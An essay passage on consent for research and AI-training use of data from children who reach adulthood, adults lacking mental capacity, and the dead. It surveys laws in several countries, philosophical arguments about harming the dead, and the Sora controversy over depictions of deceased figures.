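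In *Genomics*, the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2025) told Parliament that parents can withdraw their child at any time before the child turns 16. If they do so after the data are in the library, Genomics England won't undo research that has started, but it will allow no new research, stop collecting health records and destroy leftover samples. When the child is about 16, Genomics England will ask whether they want to stay. If it can't reach them after a reasonable number of attempts, it will withdraw them. The oldest babies in the study won't turn 16 until about 2040.

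A parent may also unsubscribe from all contact and leave the baby's data in the library. The information sheet doesn't explain how Genomics England would then find the child.

Genomics England has already begun asking young people whether they want to stay in an older study, the 100,000 Genomes Project. The project sequenced the genomes of patients with rare conditions or cancer, many of whom joined as children. *Continuing in the 100,000 Genomes Project* (2023), its leaflet for participants turning 16, explains that they can withdraw partially, which ends contact but leaves their data available for research, or fully. If they don't reply, Genomics England keeps their health data up to the age of 16 in its research library but stops collecting more. The stated reason for keeping the data is that a researcher might still find a diagnosis that helps them.

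The same organisation treats a missing answer as refusal in one study and as partial consent in the other. The difference is fairly reasonable, because a sixteen-year-old with an undiagnosed illness has something to lose if researchers stop using her genome, while most healthy babies in the Generation Study do not.

### Yes, no and no reply

*When Children Become Adults* correctly calls "re-consent" a misnomer, because the child never consented. That is also why it matters to ask for consent once the child is an adult. Under HHS guidance in the United States, a parent's earlier permission does not count as the grown child's consent, so researchers who continue to use identifiable data must obtain that consent unless a review board waives it.

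To get consent from participants who have grown up, researchers first need a working address, and the one on file may be the parents' old one. Then they write or ring, usually several times. Some people agree, some refuse, and many don't answer. The researchers can't tell whether those who don't answer never saw the letter, meant to reply and forgot, or wanted nothing to do with the study.

*An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* describes a registry of children who had proton radiotherapy, often at specialist hospitals far from home. By December 2016, 28 of those treated at Massachusetts General Hospital had turned 18. When asked whether they would stay in the registry, six agreed, two declined, and 20 didn't respond. The original rule was to remove anyone who hadn't answered after three attempts, but the hospital's review board later reversed it, so people who don't respond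 now stay in.

Adult participants are also hard to reach. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* reports that researchers tried to contact 1,833 people from three lung cancer studies to ask permission to share their data. They could not locate 678 of them. Another 252 promised to return the form but never did, and 30 were too ill to respond.

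| | Proton registry, turned 18 | Lung cancer studies, adults |
|---|---|---|
| People to contact | 28 | 1,833 |
| Agreed | 6 | 775 |
| Refused | 2 | 98 |
| Gave no answer | 20 | 960 |
| Dataset if silence means no | 6 (21%) | 775 (42%) |
| Dataset if silence means yes | 26 (93%) | 1,735 (95%) |

Whether silence counts as yes or no matters far more than the number of refusals. Nobody knows what share of silent people would have refused. If those in the lung cancer studies would have refused as often as the people who answered (98 out of 873, or 11 per cent), counting silence as yes would keep about 108 people against their wishes, while counting it as no would drop about 852 who would have been happy to stay.

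If a share r of people would refuse, and keeping the data of someone who would refuse is k times as bad as dropping the data of someone who would agree, silence should count as refusal whenever k is greater than (1 − r) / r. This threshold is about 8 if r is 11 per cent. It is 3 in the proton registry, where two of the eight people who answered refused, though eight people are far too few to rely on. For a record of radiation doses k may be below 3, but for raw video of someone's childhood home it could well be above 8.

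Leaving out people who don't respond also changes who remains in the data. In the lung cancer studies, researchers were more likely to reach women, white people, people over 50 at the time of the original study, and those who had cancer. Once reached, these groups were no more willing than others to share their data. The imbalance came from who could be found, so a study could reduce it by spending more on tracing people. A model trained only on data from those who answered would have learned less about the groups that were harder to reach.

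High rates of agreement don't by themselves justify assuming consent, because people who expect to agree may still want to be asked. Relias Media's *When child donors grow up, is further consent needed?* describes a survey in which 543 people, or 46 per cent, thought researchers should contact donors for permission to go on using samples from their childhood. Of these, 522 thought they might well agree, but only 228 of the 522 accepted the use of the samples if researchers couldn't reach them.

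Canadian teenagers gave similar answers. *Paediatric biobanking for health* cites a study in which about half of those aged 14 to 18 thought it important that researchers contact them before using their samples again, and their parents cared slightly more. About half of each group would allow continued use if contact was impossible.

Ethicists disagree about how much effort researchers must make to reach child participants who have grown up. Berkman, Howard and Wendler (2018), in *Reconsidering the Need for Reconsent at 18*, reject the prevailing view that researchers must try to get consent at 18 before they keep using stored samples. *Recontacting Pediatric Research Participants for Consent* proposes weighing any such duty against its cost and feasibility in each study. *When Children Become Adults* favours a "thick opt-out", in which the biobank contacts everyone at maturity and gives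 them a real chance to withdraw, but keeps the samples of those who don't.

*Anticipatory Waivers of Consent for Pediatric Biobanking*, by Hartsock, Schwartz and colleagues, starts from evidence that older children can often deliberate meaningfully about research. Under their proposal, as summarised in *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, a biobank could keep the samples of people who joined after the age of 12 if three attempts to reach them failed. Those who joined younger would have to agree as adults or leave. This is the most convincing of the proposals because it gives weight to what the child once said. Someone who assented at fourteen expressed a view that later silence doesn't cancel, whereas Child S, who began recording at six months, has expressed no view.

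The losses would fall on collections from infants. If the Generation Study lost people at the rate the proton registry did under its original rule, nearly eight in ten would be gone at 16. It should lose fewer, because it plans to write to families throughout the child's life.

### Whether a parent's consent runs out

European data protection law is more lenient when the child does not respond. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that a parent's consent to an online service's use of a child's data remains valid when the child becomes old enough to consent for herself. She can then confirm, change or withdraw it. If she does nothing, the company may keep using the data, but it must tell her that she can withdraw consent. In the terms of the biobank debate, this is an opt-out with a duty to inform. American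 children's privacy law gives a child less than this when she turns 13.

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, known as the Digital Omnibus, would not change the articles on withdrawing consent or on children's consent.

The guidance applies where consent is the company's legal basis, and a medical study may well use a different one even though it also asks parents to sign a form. Where the guidance applies, a girl whose mother consented for her when she was nine can withdraw that consent at 16, and the GDPR gives her a specific right to have an online service erase data it collected from her as a child. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so if the company trained a model on her messages when she was ten, with her mother's valid consent, it broke no rule on consent.

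## Adults who lack the mental capacity to consent

A girl whose mother consented for her at nine can decide for herself at sixteen, but people with dementia usually lose capacity over time. If a researcher waits to ask for their consent, they will usually be less able to give it.

### One decision at one time

*Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* restates for scientists the statutory test of mental capacity in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The law presumes that she has capacity until someone shows otherwise. Others must give her whatever practical help she needs to decide before concluding that she lacks capacity, and an unwise choice doesn't prove that she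 lacks it.

A university wants to use the recorded chats of Ruth, the care home resident, to train a model that detects dementia. A researcher tells her that the university would keep the recordings, that a computer would learn from them what dementia sounds like, that strangers might hear parts of them, and that the chats will go on even if she refuses. He asks her to explain this in her own words. If she answers that he wants to hear about her garden, she hasn't understood. If she explains it well but has forgotten the conversation by teatime, she may still have had capacity, because she only has to remember the information long enough to decide.

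Ruth needs to know who will have her voice, what they will do with it and whether she can get it back. She doesn't need to know how a model adjusts its weights, which few adults with capacity could explain when they tick a consent box. Even the information she needs is hard to provide. *Informed consent in dementia research* points out that researchers may later use a blood sample or brain scan to build an AI tool that has little to do with the study the person joined.

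Her answer may also change from day to day. In *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App*, a study of an app for finding people with dementia who go missing, a service provider said that capacity "is not an on/off button" and described people who agree one day and object the next. The researcher should ask Ruth at her best time of day, and ask again on another visit. If her answers keep changing, he should treat them as a no to training, which is hard to reverse.

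The Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act* guidance makes the researcher responsible for judging capacity, consulting care professionals as appropriate. This is practical, but researchers want participants and may be tempted to doubt people's capacity only when they refuse to take part.

Someone who can't judge a research protocol may still be able to choose a proxy. To choose her son Daniel, Ruth has to know who he is, understand that he would decide about research for her, and want him to. She can draw on decades of experience with him, whereas judging the protocol means weighing several unfamiliar facts at once. Psychiatrists in the United States have found that many people with Alzheimer's disease who couldn't consent to a drug trial could still appoint someone to decide about it. Proxies whom patients choose predict their wishes no better than the next of kin do, but Ruth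 would at least have chosen who decides for her.

### A representative, a consultee or a guardian

American research rules allow a "legally authorized representative" to consent for an adult who can't. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines the representative by reference to the applicable law, which is usually state law. But HHS has acknowledged that most states have no law specifically about consent to research. Aurora Health Care (2023), a hospital system, tells its researchers that Wisconsin and Illinois have little law on the subject. Researchers in such states often rely on the law about medical treatment. According to the Mayo Clinic, federal guidance accepts this if state law gives a "reasonable basis" for the representative's authority. Where no law applies, the definition now includes anyone the institution's own policy accepts for decisions outside research.

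In California, *Health and Safety Code section 24178*, as reproduced by the legal website Public.Law, covers consent to medical experiments on adults who lack capacity. Outside emergency rooms, a relative or other surrogate with reasonable knowledge of the person may consent, but only to experiments that relate to the person's impairment or to a serious or life-threatening disease. The surrogate may not consent if the person expresses dissent or resistance.

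The federal rules have a chapter on children but none on adults without capacity, so review boards write their own limits. The limits in the University of Utah IRB's *Ethical Considerations for Surrogate Consent* (2025) closely resemble the federal rules for children. If the research carries no more than minimal risk, an agent or guardian, a spouse, an adult child or a parent can generally consent, and siblings, grandparents and grandchildren can if there is a compelling reason. If the risk is slightly higher and the participant gains nothing, the board will consider only the first three, and the research must concern the participant's own condition.

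In England, sections 30 to 34 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allow researchers to include adults who lack capacity without anyone consenting for them. These sections cover "intrusive" research, meaning research that would be unlawful without consent if the person had capacity, but not clinical trials of medicines, which have separate rules. A research ethics committee must approve the project, which must concern a condition that impairs the person's mind or brain, or the treatment of that condition. Researchers must have reason to think the project would be less effective if it included only people who can consent. If the person won't benefit, the research must aim to produce knowledge about that condition or a similar one, carry negligible risk, and not significantly interfere with the person's freedom or privacy.

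The researcher then looks for a consultee, someone who cares for the person or takes an interest in her welfare without being paid to. He asks the consultee whether she should take part and what she would probably have wanted. Only the second answer can legally bind him. If the consultee advises that she would probably have declined, the researcher must leave her out, or withdraw her if she has already joined. If the consultee thinks she would have agreed but that taking part is a bad idea, the researcher must consider this advice but may go ahead. The consultee can't authorise the research, because its lawfulness rests on the Act and the committee's approval.

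Ruth's own objection counts separately. Under section 33, the researcher may not do anything she appears to object to, in words or by signs of resistance, except to protect her from harm or pain. He must also follow any earlier statement of hers that he knows about. These protections suit a study that records her, because she can push the microphone away, but they are much weaker for a study that reuses old recordings.

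India's approach covers personal data generally, including commercial uses. Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, if a person with a disability has a lawful guardian, a company needs the guardian's verifiable consent before it processes that person's data. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require the company to verify that a court, a designated authority or a local committee appointed the guardian. This is stricter than the check on parents, who only have to show that they are identifiable adults. The rule takes effect on 13 May 2027, according to the DPDP Wiki's *Rule 11* (2025).

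The guardian rule covers only people who cannot make legally binding decisions even with adequate support. An earlier draft covered them and children in the same rule. The Hindu (2025) reported that disability activists called this "infantilisation" and welcomed the separation, but still found the law on guardianship unclear. A wife who has cared for her husband through years of dementia but never gone to court isn't his lawful guardian, so she can't consent for him under this rule.

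| | United States (research) | England and Wales (research) | India (personal data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asked | Representative under state law or the institution's policy | Consultee, usually a relative or friend | Guardian with an official appointment |
| Effect of a yes | Consent | Advice | Consent |
| The person's own objection | Depends on the state and the review board | Normally stops the research | No separate rule |
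| If there is no such person | Usually no enrolment, unless the board waives consent | Researcher nominates an outsider | Nobody can consent as guardian |

​

The English scheme is worth copying because it does not require anyone to treat a relative's guess as the person's own consent. It works less well for people with no relatives or friends. The outsider nominated to advise instead must have no connection with the project, but usually does not know the person either, and so has little basis for advising that the person would have declined.

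### Powers over money, health and data

A power of attorney may not cover the use of a person's data, though families often assume that it settles everything. In England, a lasting power of attorney covers either property and finances or health and welfare, and neither kind clearly covers recordings of someone's voice. *Informed Decision-Making with and for People with Dementia* explains that German courts appoint legal representatives for particular groups of tasks, such as health care. A daughter whom a court appointed to decide on her father's health care therefore can't be sure that she may also license his voicemails. The GDPR has an article on parental consent for children but no equivalent for adults who lack capacity.

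Boston University's *Legally Authorized Representative for Research* (2017) lets a general health care proxy consent to research procedures only if they may directly benefit the person, which rules out most training on the person's data. A proxy whom the person appointed specifically for research may consent to whatever the person specified.

The most detailed survey of these gaps, *Canadian Consent and Capacity Regulation* (Thorogood, Dalpé and colleagues, 2018), found that Ontario's statute on health proxies excludes research, while Alberta bars agents from consenting to research that has no potential benefit to the person they represent, unless that person's directive allows it. British Columbia, Québec and Yukon let proxies consent, within limits, to research that an ethics committee has approved. Rules on personal information are generally less strict about who may act for someone. A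 daughter in Ontario may therefore have no statutory power to enrol her mother in a study but still be able to consent to the release of her mother's health records to the same researchers.

A proxy who has power over an adult's data must usually act in the adult's best interests, but that standard fits badly when only other people benefit. Thorogood and colleagues mention an Alberta rule on property that may fit better. It lets a trustee give away some of an adult's property if the adult and her dependants don't need it and there are reasonable grounds to believe she would have made the gift. Applying this rule to Ruth's recordings would give Daniel much the same answer as substituted judgment.

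### When there is no time to ask

A man arrives at hospital unconscious after a stroke, and no one knows who he is. Researchers who want to scan him in the first hour may not have time to find someone to consult about him. English law allows the scan without consultation if he needs urgent treatment, the research is also urgent, and consulting someone isn't reasonably practicable. The researchers need the agreement of a doctor who isn't involved in the project or, if there is no time to get it, must follow a procedure that the ethics committee approved in advance. They can't rely on this exception once the urgency has passed.

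Deferred consent means including someone in a study first and asking that person or a proxy for consent afterwards. The name is misleading because the later answer governs only what happens next and cannot authorise what the researchers have already done. The European Union's regulation on clinical trials is clearer than most about data already collected. If the patient or the patient's representative refuses consent, the researchers must tell them that they may object to its use.

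Data collected in emergencies tend to stay in use. *Adaptive Consent in Crisis AI* (Javed, Mussiraliyeva and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on the risk that hospitals and call centres collect records under pressure, with late or proxy consent, and later reuse them to retrain AI systems. It proposes tagging each record with who gave permission, for what and until when, and having software check the tag before every training run. It reports no experiment to support its claim that this could cut the risk of misuse by up to 40 per cent. The tags are still a sensible idea, because urgency can justify collecting a scan but hardly ever justifies training AI on it that week. The hospital can store the scan until the patient or a relative can be asked for permission.

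### Instructions written in advance

An advance research directive records what a person wants researchers to do once she can no longer decide. Thorogood, Deschênes St-Pierre and Knoppers compared eight countries' laws on proxy consent to sharing dementia data. They found that a clear earlier consent or refusal usually binds the proxy. Without one, proxies in most of the countries could agree to sharing if it was in the person's best interests, but the countries weighed past wishes, present wishes and welfare differently.

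Those differences affect individual studies. The *Protocol for the IDEAL-2 longitudinal study* describes a British project on living with dementia that would link participants' answers to routine records. If a participant in England or Wales lacked capacity, the researchers would ask a consultee for an opinion, but in Scotland they would need consent from a guardian, welfare attorney or nearest relative. *LIVE@Home.Path* reports that in Norway the next of kin may consent, based on whether the person would have agreed. Even willing participants may be unable to share their data with other scientists. *Empowered by participation* (Nikumaa, Näkki and colleagues, 2026) states that Finnish privacy law prevents the researchers from sharing individual data from their dementia study outside the research group.

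A directive could deal with AI in a few lines. Ruth might have written this one at 75:

> Universities and hospitals may use recordings of my voice to study illness, including by training computer models, if they keep the recordings and the models to themselves. Nobody may sell them or make a machine talk in my voice. If recording upsets me, the researchers must stop, but they may keep what they have. My son decides anything I haven't covered.

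The third sentence settles in advance whether her earlier wishes or her later distress should prevail, a question on which Dworkin and Dresser disagreed. The last sentence names a proxy and gives him power over her data, which her power of attorney may not do.

The main objection to advance directives for research is that a person can't give informed consent to studies that don't exist yet. Canada's research ethics policy asks that directives be as specific as possible and that researchers interpret them narrowly. Thorogood and colleagues doubt that many directives would meet the Canadian standard for informed consent to research, and they expect that proxy consent will still be needed in almost every case, with the directive as a guide. Swiss law, by contrast, accepts consent that a person documented while she had capacity. Advance refusals are easier to justify than advance consent, because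 a person needs much less information to keep a claim than to waive it. For example, she can refuse to let any company have her voice without knowing what the company's project is.

Few people write these instructions. Thorogood and colleagues report that ordinary advance directives rarely mention research, partly because the standard forms have no question about it and people are already busy with decisions about care and property. Health workers may also avoid the subject for fear of frightening patients. Adding a question to the form would take little effort. Utah's directive already records whether a proxy may consent to medical research, though a yes there gives the proxy little guidance about voice models.

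### When a participant loses capacity

Many participants in studies of ageing are likely to lose capacity. The Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging recruited more than 50,000 people aged 45 to 85, all able to consent when they joined, and plans to follow them until 2033 or death. From the age of 70, it asks participants to name a proxy for decisions about the study and to choose which parts they would want to continue, such as interviews, physical measurements or giving samples. If a participant loses capacity, the study passes these choices to the proxy. Thorogood and colleagues found no other Canadian biobank that planned ahead in this way.

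If nobody was named, or the proxy can't be reached or declines, the study goes on using the samples and data it already has. Many biobanks also continue using them after participants lose capacity, without telling participants, because they have no regular contact with them and don't know who has lost capacity. *Consent recommendations for research and international data sharing involving persons with dementia*, by a task team of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, favours broad consent designed to last after a participant loses capacity. Continued use is fair to people who knew about it when they signed. A biobank that never mentioned it is assuming that participants would agree, which is probably correct for most of them.

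English law is stricter about research that continues after a participant loses capacity. Section 34 of the Act lets researchers keep using data collected before the loss, under conditions, but only in projects that began before the Act's research rules took effect. In newer projects, if the research counts as intrusive, the ordinary rules apply once the participant can no longer consent, including the requirement to look for a consultee.

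Relatives may also ask a biobank to remove someone's data. A son may do this because he thinks his mother would hate what the biobank has become, or because her genome reveals something about his own. Thorogood and colleagues suggest that a biobank could ask for evidence that the participant's wishes had changed, since her original consent is evidence of what she wanted. They also note that the biobank would be judging a request that conflicts with its own interest in keeping the data. An independent ethics committee would be a better judge. If the data are about to go into a model, the biobank should hold them back until the committee has decided.

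### Supporting a decision instead of making it

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention distinguished legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, the skill of making decisions, which varies among all people. It concluded that removing someone's legal standing on the basis of a test of mental skill discriminates against disabled people, because in practice they are the ones who have to take the test. The committee said governments should replace proxies who decide for people with supporters who help them decide. If nobody can establish what a person wants even after serious effort, it said, others should act on the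 best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

Supporters can gather information, explain it in simpler words, go through the options with the person and tell others what she has chosen. By 2024, 18 American states and the District of Columbia had laws on such arrangements. Paul (2024) argues that people with dementia who understand the risks and responsibilities of a study should decide for themselves, even if they already have a proxy for other matters. He adds that researchers shouldn't act as supporters because they have a conflict of interest.

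Many governments and lawyers reject the committee's reading. Canada ratified the convention with a declaration that it understands Article 12 to permit substitute decisions in appropriate circumstances. One objection is that some people can't make a decision even with support. When a man in the last stage of dementia doesn't speak or respond, whoever makes the "best interpretation" of his will is doing what proxies do under substituted judgment, and calling it support may mean fewer safeguards. Another objection is that a friendly woman who agrees to everything is easy to exploit, and if her agreement to a salesman's offer is binding, equal legal standing mostly benefits the salesman.

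The second reply is convincing for permission but not for refusal. A company shouldn't be able to rely on a yes from someone who doesn't understand what she is agreeing to, however well supported she was, but it loses little by accepting a no. Québec's civil code partly recognizes this difference, since a person who lacks the general capacity to consent to research can still object if she understands its nature and consequences. Even that requirement seems too strict for training on data. If Ruth says she doesn't want a computer listening to her, her refusal should count however little she understands about computers.

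Support is also useful whichever side of the dispute is right. If Ruth chooses Daniel as her supporter while her dementia is mild, he sits in on the conversations about research and hears her reasons. When he later has to decide for her, he will have better evidence of her wishes than an unlisted telephone number.

### A speech dataset and a voice company

In a hypothetical case, a Californian university recorded 200 people with Alzheimer's disease between 2016 and 2019 as they described a picture and chatted about their lives. Eighty signed their own consent forms, and spouses signed for the other 120. The form covered "research into memory and ageing, including sharing with other researchers". A company now offers to buy a copy of the recordings to train a general model for understanding and producing speech. It needs old, hesitant voices because its current model performs badly on them.

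Research of this kind already mixes public and commercial work. *We need to think about data governance for dementia research* describes the growing interest in measuring speech through mobile devices, and warns that company involvement can strain public trust. The offer also has some merit, since people with dementia might be glad of a telephone line that could recognise their speech.

The existing signatures, including those of the 80 who signed for themselves, permitted memory research and don't cover the sale.

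The university could write to the 120 spouses again, but California's statute wouldn't give them the power to consent, because it covers only medical experiments related to the person's impairment or serious disease. A spouse might have authority from another source, such as a broadly worded power of attorney, but the university would have to read each document to find out. In England the project would probably fail before anyone looked for a consultee, because the company could train a general voice model on the voices of older people who can consent. In India, from May 2027, a spouse's signature would count only if the spouse were an officially appointed guardian.

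The company may propose removing the names and treating the recordings as anonymous. The federal regulation defines information as identifiable if the investigator can readily ascertain whose it is, and the company could argue that it can't. But a daughter would recognize her father's voice, and he may well mention his street and his old employer. Voice recordings are a good example of why the regulation requires federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

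The university should turn down the general model, even if all 120 spouses would sign. Its answer should be different for a narrower project, in which the company wanted only to recognise the speech of people with advanced dementia, for use in care, and agreed to train inside the university, release neither the audio nor the weights, and build nothing that generates voices. The company couldn't easily get the data from people with capacity, because they speak differently, and the project would benefit others with advanced dementia.

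The university would still have to establish that each wife had the authority to consent for her husband. It should then ask her what he would have said about this project, ask him too if he can respond at all, and leave out anyone whose family doesn't reply. Payment should go towards his care, not to her. Many recordings will also contain her voice in the background, prompting him, and she can consent to the use of that herself.

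The 80 who signed for themselves need the same attention, since many will have lost capacity in the seven or more years since. Some of the 200 will have died. A power of attorney ends at death, so a wife who could have decided for her husband while he was alive may have no authority to do so after he dies.

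## The data of the dead

Walter is an invented example of the 120 participants in the Californian speech study whose spouses signed for them. He died in 2021. The company that wants the recordings writes to his widow, Irene, who would like to sell. His daughter, Claire, hears about the offer and wants the university to delete the recordings. Irene's power of attorney ended when Walter died, and Claire never had one. What either may now do on his behalf depends partly on whether a sale could still wrong him.

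### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, writing around 300 BC, thought that the dead cannot be harmed. In a letter to his follower Menoeceus, he argued that everything good or bad for a person consists in sensation, which death ends, and that a person no longer exists once death arrives. He meant to cure people of the fear of dying, but the argument also covers what others do with a person's letters or recordings after death. It rests on the claims that nothing is bad for a person who never experiences it and that a harm needs a victim who exists when it happens.

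People can probably be harmed by things they never find out about. Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) describes a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but are polite to his face. Most people think his life is going worse than he believes, although he never feels the difference. Many wrongs done with data are like this, since few people find out that a company has copied their messages. It is harder to say whether the dead can be harmed, because Nagel's man is alive.

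George Pitcher, in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), argued that events after a man's death can harm him. He distinguished between describing a dead man as he is now, as bones or ash, and describing him as he was when alive. Nobody can harm the ash, but the living man had wishes about what would happen after his death, and an event that defeats them is a misfortune for him. Pitcher denied that this requires a later event to cause an earlier one. If the world blew up during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, he pointed out, Reagan would have been the second-to-last president throughout his own term, even though the explosion changed nothing that happened during it.

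Joel Feinberg, who described the child's right to an open future, adopted Pitcher's answer in *Harm to Others* (1984). For Feinberg, a person has an interest in something if he has a stake in how it turns out, and to harm him is to set back one of his interests. He doesn't have to be alive to feel satisfied or disappointed, so some interests outlast their owner. The victim is the living person, who has been in a harmed condition ever since he acquired the interest that a later event defeats. If Walter guarded his privacy from his twenties onwards and Irene sells the recordings in 2026, then he was in a harmed condition from his twenties, because his privacy would not last.

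Critics such as Joan Callahan reject this, and it does sound strange that a sale in 2026 could make Walter worse off in 1975. It seems a little less strange if we consider an engineer who spends ten years on a dam that will burst the week after her funeral. She is already wasting her effort, whether or not anyone can know it yet.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which wishes count. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness and hoping she would recover. If she recovers years later, without his knowledge, his own life hasn't gone better. So Feinberg's view needs to be limited to interests close to a person's own life, such as their reputation, secrets, work and children. A company's use of Walter's voice plausibly falls within that limit. But hardly anyone who died before about 2020 had a view about AI training, so relatives have to infer what the person would have wanted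 from how private or generous they were, as a proxy does under substituted judgment.

Some people think that only the interests of the living count. Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that the dead have no interests, but that the living have good reason to honour their wishes and the promises made to them, because everyone wants the same after their own death. A simpler version considers only the possible distress of people who loved the dead person. American law mostly takes a similar view. As Bartholomew (2024) explains in *A Right to Be Left Dead*, courts have usually held that a person's right of privacy "dies with the person", yet the Supreme Court refused to release photographs of the scene of a White House lawyer's death because his family had an interest in mourning him undisturbed. Relatives' claims of this kind weaken as the years pass.

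These views give Irene different powers. If Epicurus is right, she isn't a proxy at all, because there is nobody to act for. If Pitcher and Feinberg are right, she is a custodian. She may refuse on Walter's behalf or make a gift he would have made, but she may not sell what he would have kept, and an old friend who knew his mind might be a better custodian. The best interests standard hardly applies, since nothing can feel better or worse to him now. If only survivors count, Irene's permission waives her own claim but not Claire's, and a man who dies without family has no protection.

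The Pitcher and Feinberg view is the most convincing, mainly because it explains why breaking a deathbed promise seems wrong even when nobody else heard the promise. It also leaves relatives the least freedom.

### Who acts under the law

The GDPR does not apply to the data of dead people, and it leaves member states to make their own rules. *What Can We Do with the Data of Deceased People?*, a 2021 survey by de Miguel Beriain, Duardo Sánchez and Castillo Parrilla, listed eight countries whose data protection laws had no such rules, including Austria, Ireland and the Netherlands. Other laws still apply there, such as the rules that bind doctors to secrecy after a patient's death. But a company that needs a customer's consent to use his data may need nobody's once he dies. This can also happen when a participant dies during a medical study, and de Miguel Beriain and colleagues ask on what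 legal basis the researchers would then continue.

| | Who can act after the death | What the person can settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| France | Heirs can close accounts and object to further use | Directions about the data, general or addressed to one organisation |
| Italy | Anyone with an interest of their own, or acting to protect the dead person or for good family reasons | Can forbid this, but not at the expense of other people's economic interests or legal defence |
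| Spain | Relatives, others with close ties and heirs can see, correct or delete data | Can veto this, with exceptions about property |
| Denmark | The GDPR goes on applying for ten years | Same as for the living |
| Estonia | Any one heir can consent, normally for ten years | Consent given in life normally lasts ten years after death |
| India | A nominee | The choice of nominee |
| China | Close relatives, for their own legitimate interests | Can arrange otherwise |

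​

The French rules fit Feinberg's view best because the dead person's directions come first. France also lets health researchers use information about dead patients unless the patient objected while alive. China's Personal Information Protection Law favors the survivors. Close relatives may consult, copy, correct or delete the data for their own lawful interests, so a son can ask a company to erase his mother's messages because they embarrass him. The Estonian rule suits companies because they can go to whichever heir is most likely to agree, so Irene could sell even if Claire objected.

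India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets people nominate someone to exercise their rights if they die or become incapable, which will spare families from working out who is in charge. Those rights include seeing, correcting and erasing data and making complaints. They don't include giving new consent, so a nominee seems able to object to a use of the data but not to permit one. This division is sensible, though the drafters may not have intended it.

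The American research rules cover only living people, so after Walter's death a review board would have no reason to review his recordings to protect him. It might still have to review them to protect Irene, because she is alive and identifiable, and her voice is on the tape prompting him.

The American health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and it protects a patient's information for 50 years after death. During that time, the executor or another personal representative can authorise disclosure. The Department of Health and Human Services set the limit in 2013, reasoning that 50 years would cover the privacy interests of about two generations of living relatives. But researchers who want only dead people's records don't need the executor's authorisation. They have to assure the hospital that they need the information and will use it solely for research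 on the dead. They must also be able to document the deaths if asked. A hospital could therefore give a university thousands of dead patients' scans to train a model without asking their families.

### Control over a likeness and control over training

Heirs have much more control when someone shows a dead person on screen. Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025) reports that New York strengthened its law on 11 December 2025, with immediate effect. Anyone who uses a dead person's name, voice or likeness in products or advertising needs the heirs' consent if the person lived in New York and the likeness had commercial value at the time of death or because of it.

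New York gives dead performers extra protection against digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance. Film-makers could previously avoid liability by stating in the credits that nobody had authorised the replica. The bill *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (New York State Senate, 2025) removed that defence, extended the rule to sound recordings, and made online services liable if they ignore a notice from the heirs. Parody, news and most documentaries remain exempt. An heir can claim at least $2,000.

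The statute also covers disagreements within families. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, the rights are property and pass by will or, without one, by the ordinary rules of inheritance. If there is no will, people who together hold at least 51 per cent of the rights can enforce them, but they must act in good faith towards the other holders and share the proceeds. Heirs can't sue over uses that happened before they registered their claim with the state. The rights last 40 years, or end at once if the person left no will and no relatives. *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* notes that the original 2020 version excluded celebrities who were already dead.

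None of this covers training. If Walter had been a famous New York singer, a company could train on every interview he gave without breaking this law, as long as its product didn't use his voice or likeness. It would still have to consider copyright, which a broadcaster might own. A lawyer could argue that a model able to sing like him contains his voice, but that argument would be much weaker for a model that only transcribes speech. The real Walter was a bus mechanic, and the company would pay the same for any other hesitant old voice, so the statute would probably not protect him even if he had lived in New York.

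The difference is partly practical, because an heir can recognise a face in an advertisement, but nobody outside a company can see the files in its training set. Lawmakers have continued to extend control over the visible uses. American states that protect a likeness after death do so for 10 to 100 years, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026), and several have considered longer terms this year. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a federal bill that would make platforms remove unlicensed deepfakes. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), describes a Danish draft that would require consent from anyone a deepfake imitates and protect them for 50 years after death. It was due to take effect in July 2026, though IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, still called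 it a proposal in June.

### OpenAI and the estates

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, in late September 2025. Living users could choose whether to let other people make videos of them, but the app had no equivalent setting for the dead. Michigan Public (2025) reported that users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X without anyone's explicit consent. In California, heirs own the rights to a celebrity's likeness for 70 years, so OpenAI took a legal risk as well as a moral one.

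The families objected. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that Ilyasah Shabazz, Malcolm X's daughter, asked why AI developers weren't acting with the conscience they would want for their own families, after a video showed her father wrestling with King. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda was another critic, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. King's daughter Bernice said that many of the videos of her father were foolishness and "never rose to the level of free speech".

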